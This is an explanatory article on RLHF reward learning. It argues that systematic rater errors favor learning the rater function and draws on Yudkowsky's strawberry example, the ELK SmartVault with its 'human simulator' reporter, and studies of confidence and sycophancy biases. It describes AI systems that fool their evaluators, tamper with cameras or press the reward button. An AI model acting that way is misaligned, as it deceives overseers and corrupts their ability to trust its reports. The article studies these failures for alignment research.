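# Why systematic rater errors favor learning to model the rater over the intended target

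## Preference labels and the two functions a model could learn from them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it for goals they cannot write down as a formula, such as "answer the question helpfully". A person can usually tell which of two answers is more helpful, even if she could have written neither, and RLHF turns many thousands of these choices into a training signal.

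The raters who make these judgments are sometimes wrong, and some of their mistakes follow a pattern. A system trained on their choices could therefore learn either what makes an answer good or what makes a rater approve of it. The two are usually the same, but a well-known argument in AI safety research holds that where they differ, training favors learning what makes a rater approve. This argument depends on how the training procedure uses a rater's choice.

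### From a choice to a score

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers start with a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. They train it on questions paired with good answers until it reliably answers them. Then they collect comparisons from raters and fit a second network, the reward model, to those comparisons. Finally, they use the reward model to train the language model further.

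In a comparison, a rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Some interfaces also have the rater mark how much better it is. One of Anthropic's early interfaces used an eight-step scale from strongly preferring the first answer to strongly preferring the second, with no middle step for ties. Trainers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. The resulting preference label records that a rater judged one answer better than the other. The label is relative, and Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong, with the winner merely less so.

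The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. Developers usually build it out of the language model itself, adding a small final layer that outputs the number. To connect scores with choices they borrow the Bradley–Terry model from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, the judge picks A three times in four. Writing each strength as e^r, where e is about 2.718, lets the score r be any number at all, and a little algebra then gives

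P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred. If A scores 2 points above B, the chance is 88%, and if A scores 2 points below, it is 12%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

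At the start the scores are close to meaningless, and training has to make them predict the labels. For each label the training program takes the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice, and computes the negative logarithm of it:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

A model incurs a loss of 0.13 on a label if it scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores the two equally, and 2.13 if it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher. The training loss is the average of these losses over all the labels, and it measures how badly the model predicts them.

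Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. It works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times with fresh labels. The worse the model predicts a label, the harder that label pushes on the score gap. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the force equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. A label predicted at 88% therefore pushes with a force of 0.12, while one predicted at 12% pushes with a force of 0.88, about seven times as hard.

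This calculation uses only the scores and the rater's choice, so whether the winning answer was true matters only to the extent that it affected that choice.

### From the score to the system

Once the reward model predicts the labels well, it replaces the rater, so no person needs to read the answers produced in the next stage. The language model, now called the policy, answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the score is at best a proxy for what the developers want, they usually add a penalty that keeps the policy from moving too far from its starting point. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) includes such a term in its formal account of the method.

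Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, a technique from 2023, trains the policy directly on the preference labels, with a loss of the same logistic form. The policy still has to fit the raters' choices, so the question of what the model learns from those choices is the same under both techniques.

### The intended function and the rater function

A function is a rule that assigns a value to every possible input. A trained reward model is one such function, and many others could fit the same labels. Two of them matter most for the argument.

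The intended function scores each output by the designers' standard of quality. The rater function assigns each output the judgment the rater would give, mistakes included. Casper and colleagues separate the two in their notation. They posit a human whose desires match some reward function, and they model each label as the result of a different function of the human, the example and random noise. Trainers have the labels but must infer the reward function.

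Judging "how good it really is" requires a standard, and for most tasks nobody has written one down. A common proposal is to use idealized preferences, meaning what a person would prefer if she were informed and reasoned well. For a question about local history, that might mean the answer she would pick after a day in the town archive. Designers could choose a different version of the intended function, such as factual accuracy. Whichever standard they choose, the argument requires that the rater's actual judgments depart from it systematically.

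On some matters, preference labels hardly depart from the intended target. If designers want a tone that readers find warm, the readers' reaction is close to being the standard, so a rater can get little wrong. Such matters make up a fair part of preference training, which Lambert describes as largely about style and tastes that are hard to quantify. The two functions differ when an answer makes claims about the world, and they differ most on claims the rater cannot check.

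A model could learn the intended function, the rater's idealized preferences, or the rater function from the labels, because any of them can supply the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. Scores from the intended function predict that the rater will pick the better answer. Scores from idealized preferences predict the answer she would pick with full information, and scores from the rater function predict the answer she will actually pick. All three predictions agree on every pair that the rater judges correctly.

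### A running example

Suppose developers collect 100,000 comparisons, each between two answers to a factual question. In 99,000 of them, the rater can check what the answers claim, and she prefers the more accurate one. In the other 1,000, the answers depend on a claim she cannot check, and she always prefers the more confident answer, which is false.

One of the 1,000 might be about the year a small town's bridge opened. The first answer gives an exact date, 4 May 1887, and is wrong. The second explains that the surviving records disagree and that the 1890s are most likely, which is right. The rater can't check the records, and the exact date sounds better informed, so she picks the first answer.

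The intended function here scores accuracy. The rater function is a slightly longer rule that scores accuracy where the rater can check it and confidence where she cannot. The two rules pick different winners in 1% of the pairs.

The example assumes that the network has two abilities. It can tell which answer is more accurate even in pairs the rater got wrong, since otherwise it could not apply accuracy as a rule to every pair. It can also tell which claims a rater would be unable to check. Weak models may lack one or both abilities, and whether the argument holds for them is a separate question.

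The 1% figure keeps the arithmetic easy and is not an estimate of how often raters err. Real labels are much messier. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two people judged the same 50 pairs of answers for helpfulness and agreed on 80% of them. On 50 pairs of summaries, they agreed on only 60%. Both judges were co-authors of the paper and worked from the same instructions, so they were probably more careful than most hired raters. Such disagreement mixes carelessness with honest differences of taste, and it doesn't measure how many mistakes follow a pattern. There is some evidence for the pattern in the example. Casper and colleagues report that language models trained with human feedback can sound confident when they are wrong, which can lead people to rate them more favorably.

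### The argument and where it comes from

Preference labels record what raters chose. Training adjusts a model to predict those choices as well as it can, and the labels are its only information about what the designers wanted. Where raters choose correctly, the intended function and the rater function predict the same choices, so the labels do not distinguish them. Where raters err systematically, a model that has learned the intended function mispredicts the label and incurs a loss, while a model that has learned the rater function predicts it correctly. The labels therefore favor modeling the rater because of the cases in which the designers would most want the model to disagree with the rater.

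Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) made a version of this point in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, published on Arbital. He observed that labels come at the end of a chain of causes, which in his example runs from a strawberry through a rater's mind to a button, and that concepts nearer the button should fit the labels better. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) noted in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report, that if the human who supplies the labels ever makes a mistake, training will prefer a model that copies the human. Item 20 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, June 2022) makes the point in terms of raters' systematic errors.

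All three reason from the structure of training, and none reports an experiment. Yudkowsky considers the problem one of the central obstacles to building a safe system, while Christiano and colleagues mostly set human mistakes aside. They did so partly because they thought developers might find ways to make such mistakes very rare, and partly because they thought it was easier to start with labels that contain no mistakes, a case that already looked quite hard to them.

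A July 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues brought a related concern into the mainstream RLHF literature. They write that reward models learn from human approval, not from ground-truth ratings of what is desirable, so a policy can exploit the difference between the two. They call this problem "fundamental", meaning that no improvement within RLHF would remove it.

### Human raters, AI raters and automatic checks

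How much this matters in practice depends partly on how much developers still rely on human choices. In early 2023, RLHF was most of what people meant by training a chatbot after its first pass over web text. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes it as one component among several. For mathematics, code and other fields where a program can verify the result, developers now train heavily on automatic checks. For much of the rest, they use AI raters, which are language models that compare two outputs in place of a person. Anthropic gave this practice its name when it introduced a method in which a model picks the better output using a written list of principles. Since late 2024, developers have also had models write a checklist for each prompt and award points for each item an answer satisfies. This extends this kind of training to questions with no single verifiable answer.

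Cost drives much of the shift to AI labels. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and an AI label less than a cent. Banerjee and colleagues compared the two at equal spending, estimating $1.30 for a human-labeled example and one to two cents for an AI-made one. On helpfulness, the AI-made data did at least as well as the human data at every budget from $100 to $1,000. The human data did better only at $13,000, and only for two of the three base models. On summaries, the human data never did better. These results need some care because another AI judged the outcomes, and training on AI labels may partly teach a model to produce what AI judges rate highly. The judge did agree with each of the two human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

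Companies still use human labels. Lambert reports that they often regard these labels as a major advantage over competitors, and that NVIDIA has trained models on a mixture of human and AI feedback. The proportions used for the latest leading models are not public.

The argument also applies when the rater is not human. Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI labels "low-noise and high-bias". By this rule, an AI rater makes fewer random errors, which no feature of the case predicts, and more systematic ones, which recur in similar cases. The AI rater that labeled data for Banerjee and colleagues voted 32 times on each pair, and on average 92% of its votes on helpfulness and 88% on summaries matched its own majority verdict. Consistent votes can still be wrong, and if a rater prefers the confident falsehood in all 32 votes, a model can learn that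 error. Automatic checks can also make systematic errors. If a set of software tests never tries an empty input, it will approve programs that fail only on empty input, and training against those tests will reward them.

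## When raters are right, many functions fit the labels equally well

If raters never made mistakes, the running example would contain only the 99,000 pairs that the rater judges correctly. A model that scores accuracy and a model that scores whatever the rater will prefer would then predict the same winner in every pair. If both put the winner 2 points ahead, both have a loss of 0.13 per label, and their losses would still be equal after another million such labels. The developers still need to know which model they have, because users will ask about the town bridge, and the two models pick different answers to those questions.

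Some freedom of this kind is harmless, such as adding a constant to every score. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical review, notes that in general no single reward function fits a set of preferences best, but that fixing the score of one reference answer makes the best-fitting function unique. However, the labels can determine scores only for answers that raters compared, and they did not compare the answers about the bridge.

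### The strawberry and the button

Yudkowsky's strawberry example shows how different functions can come to fit the same labels. Designers want an AI system to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach it what a strawberry is, one person places various objects on the pedestal while another watches and presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. Each label is the last event in a chain. A farm grows the strawberry, the first person carries it to the pedestal, and the watcher sees it, judges it to be a strawberry, and presses the button.

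A classifier could learn any link in this chain: "a strawberry is on the pedestal", "something from a strawberry farm is on the pedestal", "the watcher believes a strawberry is on the pedestal" or "something pressed the button". If the watcher never makes a mistake and every strawberry she sees is a real one from a farm, all four rules give the same label to every training case. But a realistic plastic strawberry would satisfy only the last two rules, because the watcher would mistake it for a real one and press the button. A small robot that ran to the button and pressed it would satisfy only the last rule.

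Yudkowsky points out that letting the system ask about doubtful cases fails if it asks by trying them. Suppose it builds a fake strawberry good enough to fool the watcher and puts it on the pedestal to find out whether fakes count. She will press the button. The trial distinguishes between functions that fit the earlier labels equally well, but only by creating a case that she misjudges. Describing the fake to her in words might work better, since she could then explain that she meant real strawberries.

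Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that concepts nearer the button fit the labels better, holds only if the training cases include mistakes of this sort, because without them every link in the chain fits equally well.

Labels also give little information when two qualities of an answer usually agree. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) calculates how often labels can separate two qualities, such as truthfulness and instruction-following. A label carries information about their relative weight only when one answer is more truthful and the other follows the instructions better. If both qualities are normally distributed with correlation ρ, this happens in a share 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs. That is half of the pairs when the qualities are independent and about 14% when the correlation is 0.9. At that correlation, a few odd labels can swing the estimated weights. At a correlation of 1 the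 share is zero, as it is for accuracy and rater approval wherever raters judge correctly.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues built their report around a case in which a tie between functions could be harmful. An AI system called the SmartVault guards a diamond, using a camera and a large array of machinery that no person fully understands. Its predictor is a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video it predicts the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose predicted video they would approve of. But some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

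The predictor must account for the swap somewhere in its calculations to predict that video correctly. The designers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can be confident about what happened, and hope it will also answer truthfully in cases that people cannot follow.

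To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose nodes stand for facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room or what the voltage on a wire is, and whose arrows show which facts depend on which. Given the values of some nodes, one can calculate how probable the values of the others are. The researchers acknowledge that real neural networks are messier, but they argue that a training method should work at least in this simple case.

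One reporter that would fit the labels is the direct translator, which converts the facts the predictor has worked out into the facts people talk about. A person's network might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's network might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and sets the person's node to match.

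Another is the human simulator, which takes only the actions and the predicted video and answers with what a person who saw them would conclude.

Both reporters answer that the diamond is there if it stays on its pedestal, and that it is gone if a thief carries it off in full view of the camera. Their answers match in every case that people judge correctly, so their training losses match too. If the vault's machinery swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is there. The training set has no such cases because people could not have labeled them reliably. If training happens to produce the human simulator, any plan that fools people will also pass the reporter's check.

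### Which function is simpler?

Any finite set of labels leaves some freedom of this kind, and it usually does no harm. A reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana" would fit labels from 2021 perfectly, but Christiano and colleagues don't worry about it because they think ordinary training methods would avoid it. Since the labels can't rule this reporter out, avoiding it depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to find some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because it contains no arbitrary exception.

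Many people expect inductive bias to favor honesty. Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes the hope that training will find some simple way to translate a model's picture of the world into language. After seven years of conversations with machine learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists among them were counting on something like this. But he also thought that predicting what a person would answer is a natural thing to learn, especially for a system whose task already involves predicting people.

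Developers can try to influence which function training finds by adding a penalty to the training loss, a practice called regularization. Christiano and colleagues first consider penalizing complexity, the amount of information needed to specify the reporter. The human simulator has to contain an entire model of how people think, including their concepts, the relationships among them and a method for drawing inferences. The direct translator needs only a rule for finding each concept in the predictor's calculations, which sounds shorter, so the penalty should favor it.

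Their counterexample is a very large predictor. The human model stays the same size as the predictor grows, but the translation rules may get longer. Suppose someone asks how many people are in a room. Translation is fairly easy if the predictor represents the room as solid objects. If it represents molecules, atoms, or fields, the translator has to work up from those to people, and each extra layer can lengthen the rules. At some point, translating could take more information than simulating the human. The report concedes that the physics example is not very realistic and could not be extended forever, but still considers it plausible that translation is already complicated for existing deep learning models.

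Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), written before the vault report, counts complexity differently. Its system answers questions about future events, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight, so it needs a model of the world that includes people. Simulating the person who writes the labels then adds little complexity, because the system only has to look up what that person will write. Answering honestly adds much more, because it requires rules that connect the model of the world to language.

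Christiano illustrates this with invented numbers. He supposes that the model of the world takes a trillion bits (N), the language rules take 10,000, and the instruction to look up the human's answer takes 1,000. The honest model then takes N + 10,000 bits, and the one that predicts people takes N + 1,000. In the usual way of formalizing a preference for simplicity, each extra bit halves a function's starting probability, so the honest model starts out 2^9,000 times less likely. So if the system already has a model of people, the report's main argument for the direct translator mostly disappears.

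He also proposed a way to close the gap. The system would learn both methods of answering, and training would use the requirement that they agree on the training set to help fill in its model of people. Very few possible models of people speak the language correctly, so if the language rules are already in place, requiring agreement rules out almost all the rest and saves around 10,000 bits. The two methods take 11,000 bits between them, so the total comes to about N + 1,000, the same as for predicting people alone. By Christiano's own account, this can only remove honesty's disadvantage, and something else would have to make training favor it. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up by someone who worked with him on the idea, found numerous problems with it and patched some of them.

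In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano found that copying people might still be simpler even if the system doesn't need a model of them for some other purpose. He considers an idealized person who has beliefs about which histories of the world are likely, and a rule for what she would observe in each. Given a video, she infers the history behind it. To copy her, a system needs her beliefs and her observation rule. To answer as intended, it needs a map from its own picture of the world to hers, which might, for instance, group tiny parts into objects or sort plants into the categories people use. The map could be longer than the beliefs and the rule together, though Christiano described this argument as shaky. A good map might already determine most of the person's beliefs, in which case the length saved in describing those beliefs would largely offset the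 length of the map.

### Which function is faster?

The other obvious penalty is on computation. The human simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even a simple question, whereas the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. A very large predictor is again a problem, because a translator that must consult much of a network with ten trillion nodes will be slow too. But this time the human simulator's work may also grow, because it has to draw the best inferences it can, and in a complicated world those can take any amount of computation. The direct translator reuses the predictor's inferences, so it might stay faster.

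That depends on the training cases. If they call only for easy inferences, the human simulator needs a fixed amount of computation, and translation becomes slower once the predictor is large enough. Extremely hard inferences don't help either. Nobody can read an encrypted message without the key, so both reporters might be equally unable to answer a question about one. The designers would need cases in between, where reasoning from the video takes much more computation than looking up the answer. Christiano and colleagues thought this approach was much more promising than the complexity penalty, but they left finding such a dataset as an open problem.

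A related penalty applies to reporters that rely on the last things the predictor computes, much as a designer in the strawberry example might forbid the system from relying on the button. The predictor computes the video last. Suppose a thief puts a false screen in front of the camera, and the screen tears long after the theft. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has worked out whether the video will reveal it.

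The counterexample is a more careful thief, who rigs the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor may not yet have computed whether he takes the diamond, but it has computed enough to show that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can therefore answer "safe" before the honest reporter can answer.

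In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which published the report, ran a contest for better ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. It groups about 90% of the proposals into families and gives a counterexample for each family. Some counterexamples are weaker than others because they need extra pessimistic assumptions about what is easy to compute. The center awarded its main prizes to proposals that only these weaker counterexamples could defeat.

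### Functions that are neither honest nor simple copies

The human simulator gives the same answers for a real diamond and a perfect fake, so one family of contest entries would reward a reporter whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. But a reporter could earn that reward without either translating the state or giving the answer a person would give. It could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that fit the video. Its answers would vary, and each would seem reasonable to a person, but they would have nothing to do with what had happened in the vault.

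A more worrying example comes from an attempt to improve the labels by having a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and supply the labels. Suppose a person could discover a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. The watchers think of three others, find no sign of them, and conclude that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the watchers gives the wrong answer and incurs a loss, while the direct translator answers correctly.

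A third kind of reporter also gets it right by making the best inferences it can from the video and the actions using human concepts, which here means checking for all hundred flaws. Its answers match the direct translator's throughout the training set, including the cases where the watchers fail. They stop matching when the vault exploits something that no human concept covers, such as a fact about transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under harmless-looking conditions. Better labels therefore rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary watcher, but they don't distinguish the direct translator from a reporter that simulates a much more thorough watcher.

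*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* goes further and disputes that a reporter trained on perfect labels would learn to predict people at all. It argues that working out the answer is simpler to learn than working out what people will say, because predicting people requires the same reasoning plus one more step. The likely failure is then a reporter that works out answers itself and ignores the predictor. It would get the hard cases wrong because it lacks the ability to solve them. The human simulator is only one of the functions that fit the labels.

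This is a fair point about error-free labels, and it means that a tie need not lead the model to learn the rater function. But someone relying on the vault gets a wrong answer in either case. The post also accepts that the more human biases show up in the labels, the more likely a model is to learn to predict people.

### Raters who know everything

In the ties discussed so far, raters are right about the training cases but would be wrong about others. In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre suggested to the alignment researcher John Wentworth that the problem would disappear if raters could never be wrong about anything. Wentworth agreed that it roughly would, but said omniscient raters would still leave some things undetermined. If humans are happy in training exactly when the ratings indicate happy humans, the labels don't determine which of the two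 the system ends up pursuing. That would depend on other factors, such as which is simpler. Even with omniscient raters, Wentworth expected the two to generalize differently outside training.

In the strawberry example, an all-knowing watcher never mistakes a plastic strawberry for a real one, so her belief always matches whether the strawberry is real. But the robot can still press the button, so her omniscience doesn't guarantee that every recorded rating comes from her judgment. A system that pursues recorded ratings could fill the database with them itself.

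Wentworth's first reply to Tyre also dealt with ordinary raters. Because they make mistakes, good ratings do not always mean happy humans, and where the two differ in training, selection favors the ratings. This effect is separate from the tie that arises when labels are correct. Christiano's 2021 post gives two reasons why a model might learn to predict people. Doing so may be simpler, and it also fits the labels better whenever people err. Any advantage in simplicity has a fixed size, while the advantage in fit grows with each new mistake. Christiano argues that even a small advantage in fit will eventually dominate in a large enough dataset. Perfect labels would remove the advantage in fit but not the one in simplicity.

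### Recent attempts to settle the tie

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that makes predictions, for example about whether a piece of code is correct, and an evaluator that gives feedback based on its best guess at the truth. The alternative to an honest agent is an "evaluation simulator", which generalizes the human simulator to any kind of evaluator. The paper proves one theorem about evaluators that make learnable mistakes during training, and another about an evaluator that makes none in training but would make some under conditions that training did not include. If the training method does not distinguish among agents that perform well in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

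The theorem shows that good behavior in training cannot guarantee honesty when the training method doesn't favor some agents over others. Real training methods do favor some agents, and the theorem doesn't estimate how often they would produce the honest one. As in the vault report, that depends on inductive bias.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use that bias. Its method trains a language model on judgments from evaluators ranging from poor to good, along with information about how good each one is, then prompts the model at deployment for the judgment of an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model already has much of the knowledge an ideal evaluator would need, and the paper cites evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct. But no judgment in training comes from an ideal evaluator, so a model could fit the training data either by extending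 the trend toward the truth or by treating "ideal" as meaning the best evaluator it has seen.

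## Random mistakes average out and systematic mistakes do not

When raters occasionally click the wrong button, they add noise to the labels that averages out in a large enough dataset. But if they keep preferring the confident answer when they can't check the facts, collecting more labels of the same kind will not remove the error.

### What makes a mistake random or systematic

A case x is a prompt with two answers, one of which is better by the designers' standard, and e(x) is the probability that a rater picks the worse one. Errors are purely random if e(x) is the same in every case, say 20%, and one mistake doesn't make another more likely. Nothing in the prompt or the answers then helps predict the next mistake. Errors are systematic to the extent that e(x) varies with features of the case. For example, e(x) might be 5% for arithmetic questions and 90% for confident claims about town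 archives. In the running example, e(x) is 0 in 99,000 pairs and 1 in the other 1,000.

Most raters make both kinds of mistake, and pooling raters can turn systematic mistakes into random ones. If one rater dislikes bulleted lists and another loves them, their biases partly cancel in a dataset that mixes their labels, but a bias that most raters share remains.

A rater's mood can cause random or systematic mistakes. If tiredness makes her careless, a model that sees only the text can't predict her mistakes, but it can if tiredness makes her favor the shorter answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in the rater's state systematically distort preference labels, and notes that earlier work on annotators often found structure in their disagreements rather than just noise.

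### What a model learns from imperfect labels

Suppose similar cases come up many times and raters pick answer A in a share q of them. If a model gives A the probability p, its average loss is

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

The slope of this curve, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q, and the loss rises on either side. If raters pick A 80% of the time, predicting 80% gives an average loss of 0.50, predicting 95% gives 0.64, and predicting 50% gives 0.69. The model with the lowest expected loss is therefore the one that gives each answer the probability that a rater will pick it, given everything the model can detect about the case.

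Now add random mistakes. Suppose careful raters would pick A with probability c, and a random slip reverses any choice with probability ε. The share of labels that favor A is then q = ε + (1 − 2ε)c, which rearranges to

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(c − 1/2).

As long as ε is below one half, q stays on the same side of one half as c. If raters slip in 20% of choices, a 90% preference shrinks to 74% and a 60% preference to 56%. The model becomes less confident, but it favors the same answer in every case.

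*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extends this reasoning to any number of labels, K. If random mistakes fall evenly on the K − 1 wrong labels and the error rate is below (K − 1)/K, certain kinds of network still reach the best achievable accuracy, given enough data. Below that limit, the right label is still more common than any single wrong one. The limit is 50% for two labels and 90% for ten.

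Mistakes that affect one answer more than the other can do harm even when raters make them much less than half the time. Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time. Ordinary raters reverse 30% of the choices that should go to A but only 10% of those that should go to B, perhaps because B sounds more confident. A's share of the labels falls to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46%, so the model favors B. This happens only in close cases, since A would still get 70% of the labels if careful raters always picked it. According to a 1992 result that Priebe and colleagues build on, error rates of 30% and 10% can leave a classifier with twice the best achievable error rate, even with unlimited data.

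### Five raters and a biased score

Developers often ask several raters about the same pair and keep the majority choice. If five raters each err 20% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong in about 5.8% of cases. With eleven raters the figure is about 1.2%. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters are right more often than not and err independently, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. This result is now called the Condorcet jury theorem.

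Now suppose the five raters still err on 20% of pairs each, but all on the same pairs, because they all believe the same kind of confidently stated falsehood. The majority is always wrong on those pairs, so five raters are no better than one. Each rater is 80% accurate in both groups, so checking one rater's accuracy would not reveal the difference. Checking how often raters agree would make the raters who share the error look more reliable, because they agree on every pair, while two independent raters agree on 68% of pairs (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%).

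A bias can also make a rater more likely to choose an answer without deciding every choice. Suppose a rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula but scores each answer by its quality plus 1.2 times its confidence. A false answer is 0.5 worse than the true one and 1 unit more confident. By quality alone it would win with probability σ(−0.5), about 38%. The rater scores it 0.7 higher than the true answer, so it wins with probability σ(0.7), about 67%. With 100 such comparisons, the observed share of wins will usually be within ten points of 67%, and with 10,000 it will usually be within one point. Extra labels make the estimate more precise, but they don't move it toward the 38% that quality alone would give.

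A blind spot can make raters systematically wrong even if they have no preference for falsehood. Casper and colleagues give an example in which one type of action is always worth 1, and raters always see this. Another type is worth 10, but raters recognize its value only 40% of the time and otherwise consider it worthless. The better type loses 60% of the comparisons, so it ranks lower. This reversal happens because the comparisons record only which action won. With numerical scores, the better type would have averaged 4 and ranked higher.

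### Mistakes that human raters share

The best evidence that real raters make the mistake in the running example comes from *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). Language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to answer normally, sound authoritative, sound cautious and unsure, use simpler language, or use more complex language. Crowdworkers then marked errors in 1,500 answers, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues carefully checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

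| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | The researchers found them in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By the researchers' count, the authoritative answers had the most factual errors of the three styles, but crowdworkers flagged the fewest errors in them. This is a systematic error, because the tone of an answer predicts whether raters will miss its mistakes. The researchers' percentages are rough, because they checked only about 60 answers in each style, and they acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased judges. Marking errors is also a different task from choosing the better answer. But a separate group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, and their ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues could not tell how much of this correlation arose because better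 answers sound more assertive.

In the same paper, raters also gave lower marks for factual accuracy when researchers showed them an answer that a model had written to a different question. The answer deserved lower marks for relevance, but its facts were as true or false as before. A poor first impression may have affected the raters' other judgments.

Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that optimizing models for human preferences can make them sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. A likely explanation is that the preferences partly reward agreement. However, Casper and colleagues note that language models can be sycophantic before any preference training, and that it is unclear how much the training adds.

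More time may not help raters much when the task is hard. In a 2022 study that Casper and colleagues describe, people with unlimited time to check summaries missed over half of the critical errors. Instructions can also cause mistakes that raters share. Raters asked to select text that satisfies certain constraints may come to prefer evasive, uninformative answers.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured the random part of rater error more directly by having ten participants judge the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. A rater with a settled preference who errs at random 20% of the time would also agree with herself 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is small, and the participants were judging which answer they would rather receive, so some may have changed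 their minds. A repeat test can't detect a settled bias, because a rater who falls for a confident falsehood the first time will probably fall for it again.

According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), raters often have no real preference about greetings and routine exchanges, and rate them only because the task requires it. Those ratings should behave much like random noise. When an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, raters judge it by whichever quality stands out, and under time pressure they may rely on superficial features. These habits are more likely to cause systematic errors, because the text of the answer influences what stands out.

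Researchers do not find every bias they look for. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI system's annotations of tables of emissions data. They had a weak tendency to report too few errors, which saved them work, and their attitudes toward AI influenced their judgments. But contrary to the researchers' expectations, an early run of good or bad annotations did not affect how they treated later ones.

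### Mistakes that AI raters share

Researchers can test AI raters on thousands of cases cheaply, so the measurements here are more detailed. A common one is the correlation between two raters' errors. It is 0 if knowing that one rater erred on a case reveals nothing about whether the other did, and 1 if they always err together. Purely random errors would give a correlation of 0. From the average correlation ρ, one can estimate how many independent raters would carry as much information as a panel of n:

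effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The dataset included 100 human judgments of each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the human majority. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Kohli calculated that a majority vote of nine independent raters with the same error rates would have been about 94% accurate. The models' majority vote was 72.0% accurate, and the best single model was 71.8% accurate.

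All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Nine models guessing at random among the three possible answers would all be wrong on only about 26 pairs, and these models were far more accurate than that. Something in those 51 pairs led the whole panel to the wrong answer. Many of the errors also went in the same direction, with wrong answers of "contradiction" making up 51% of the mistakes on these pairs. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent raters. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

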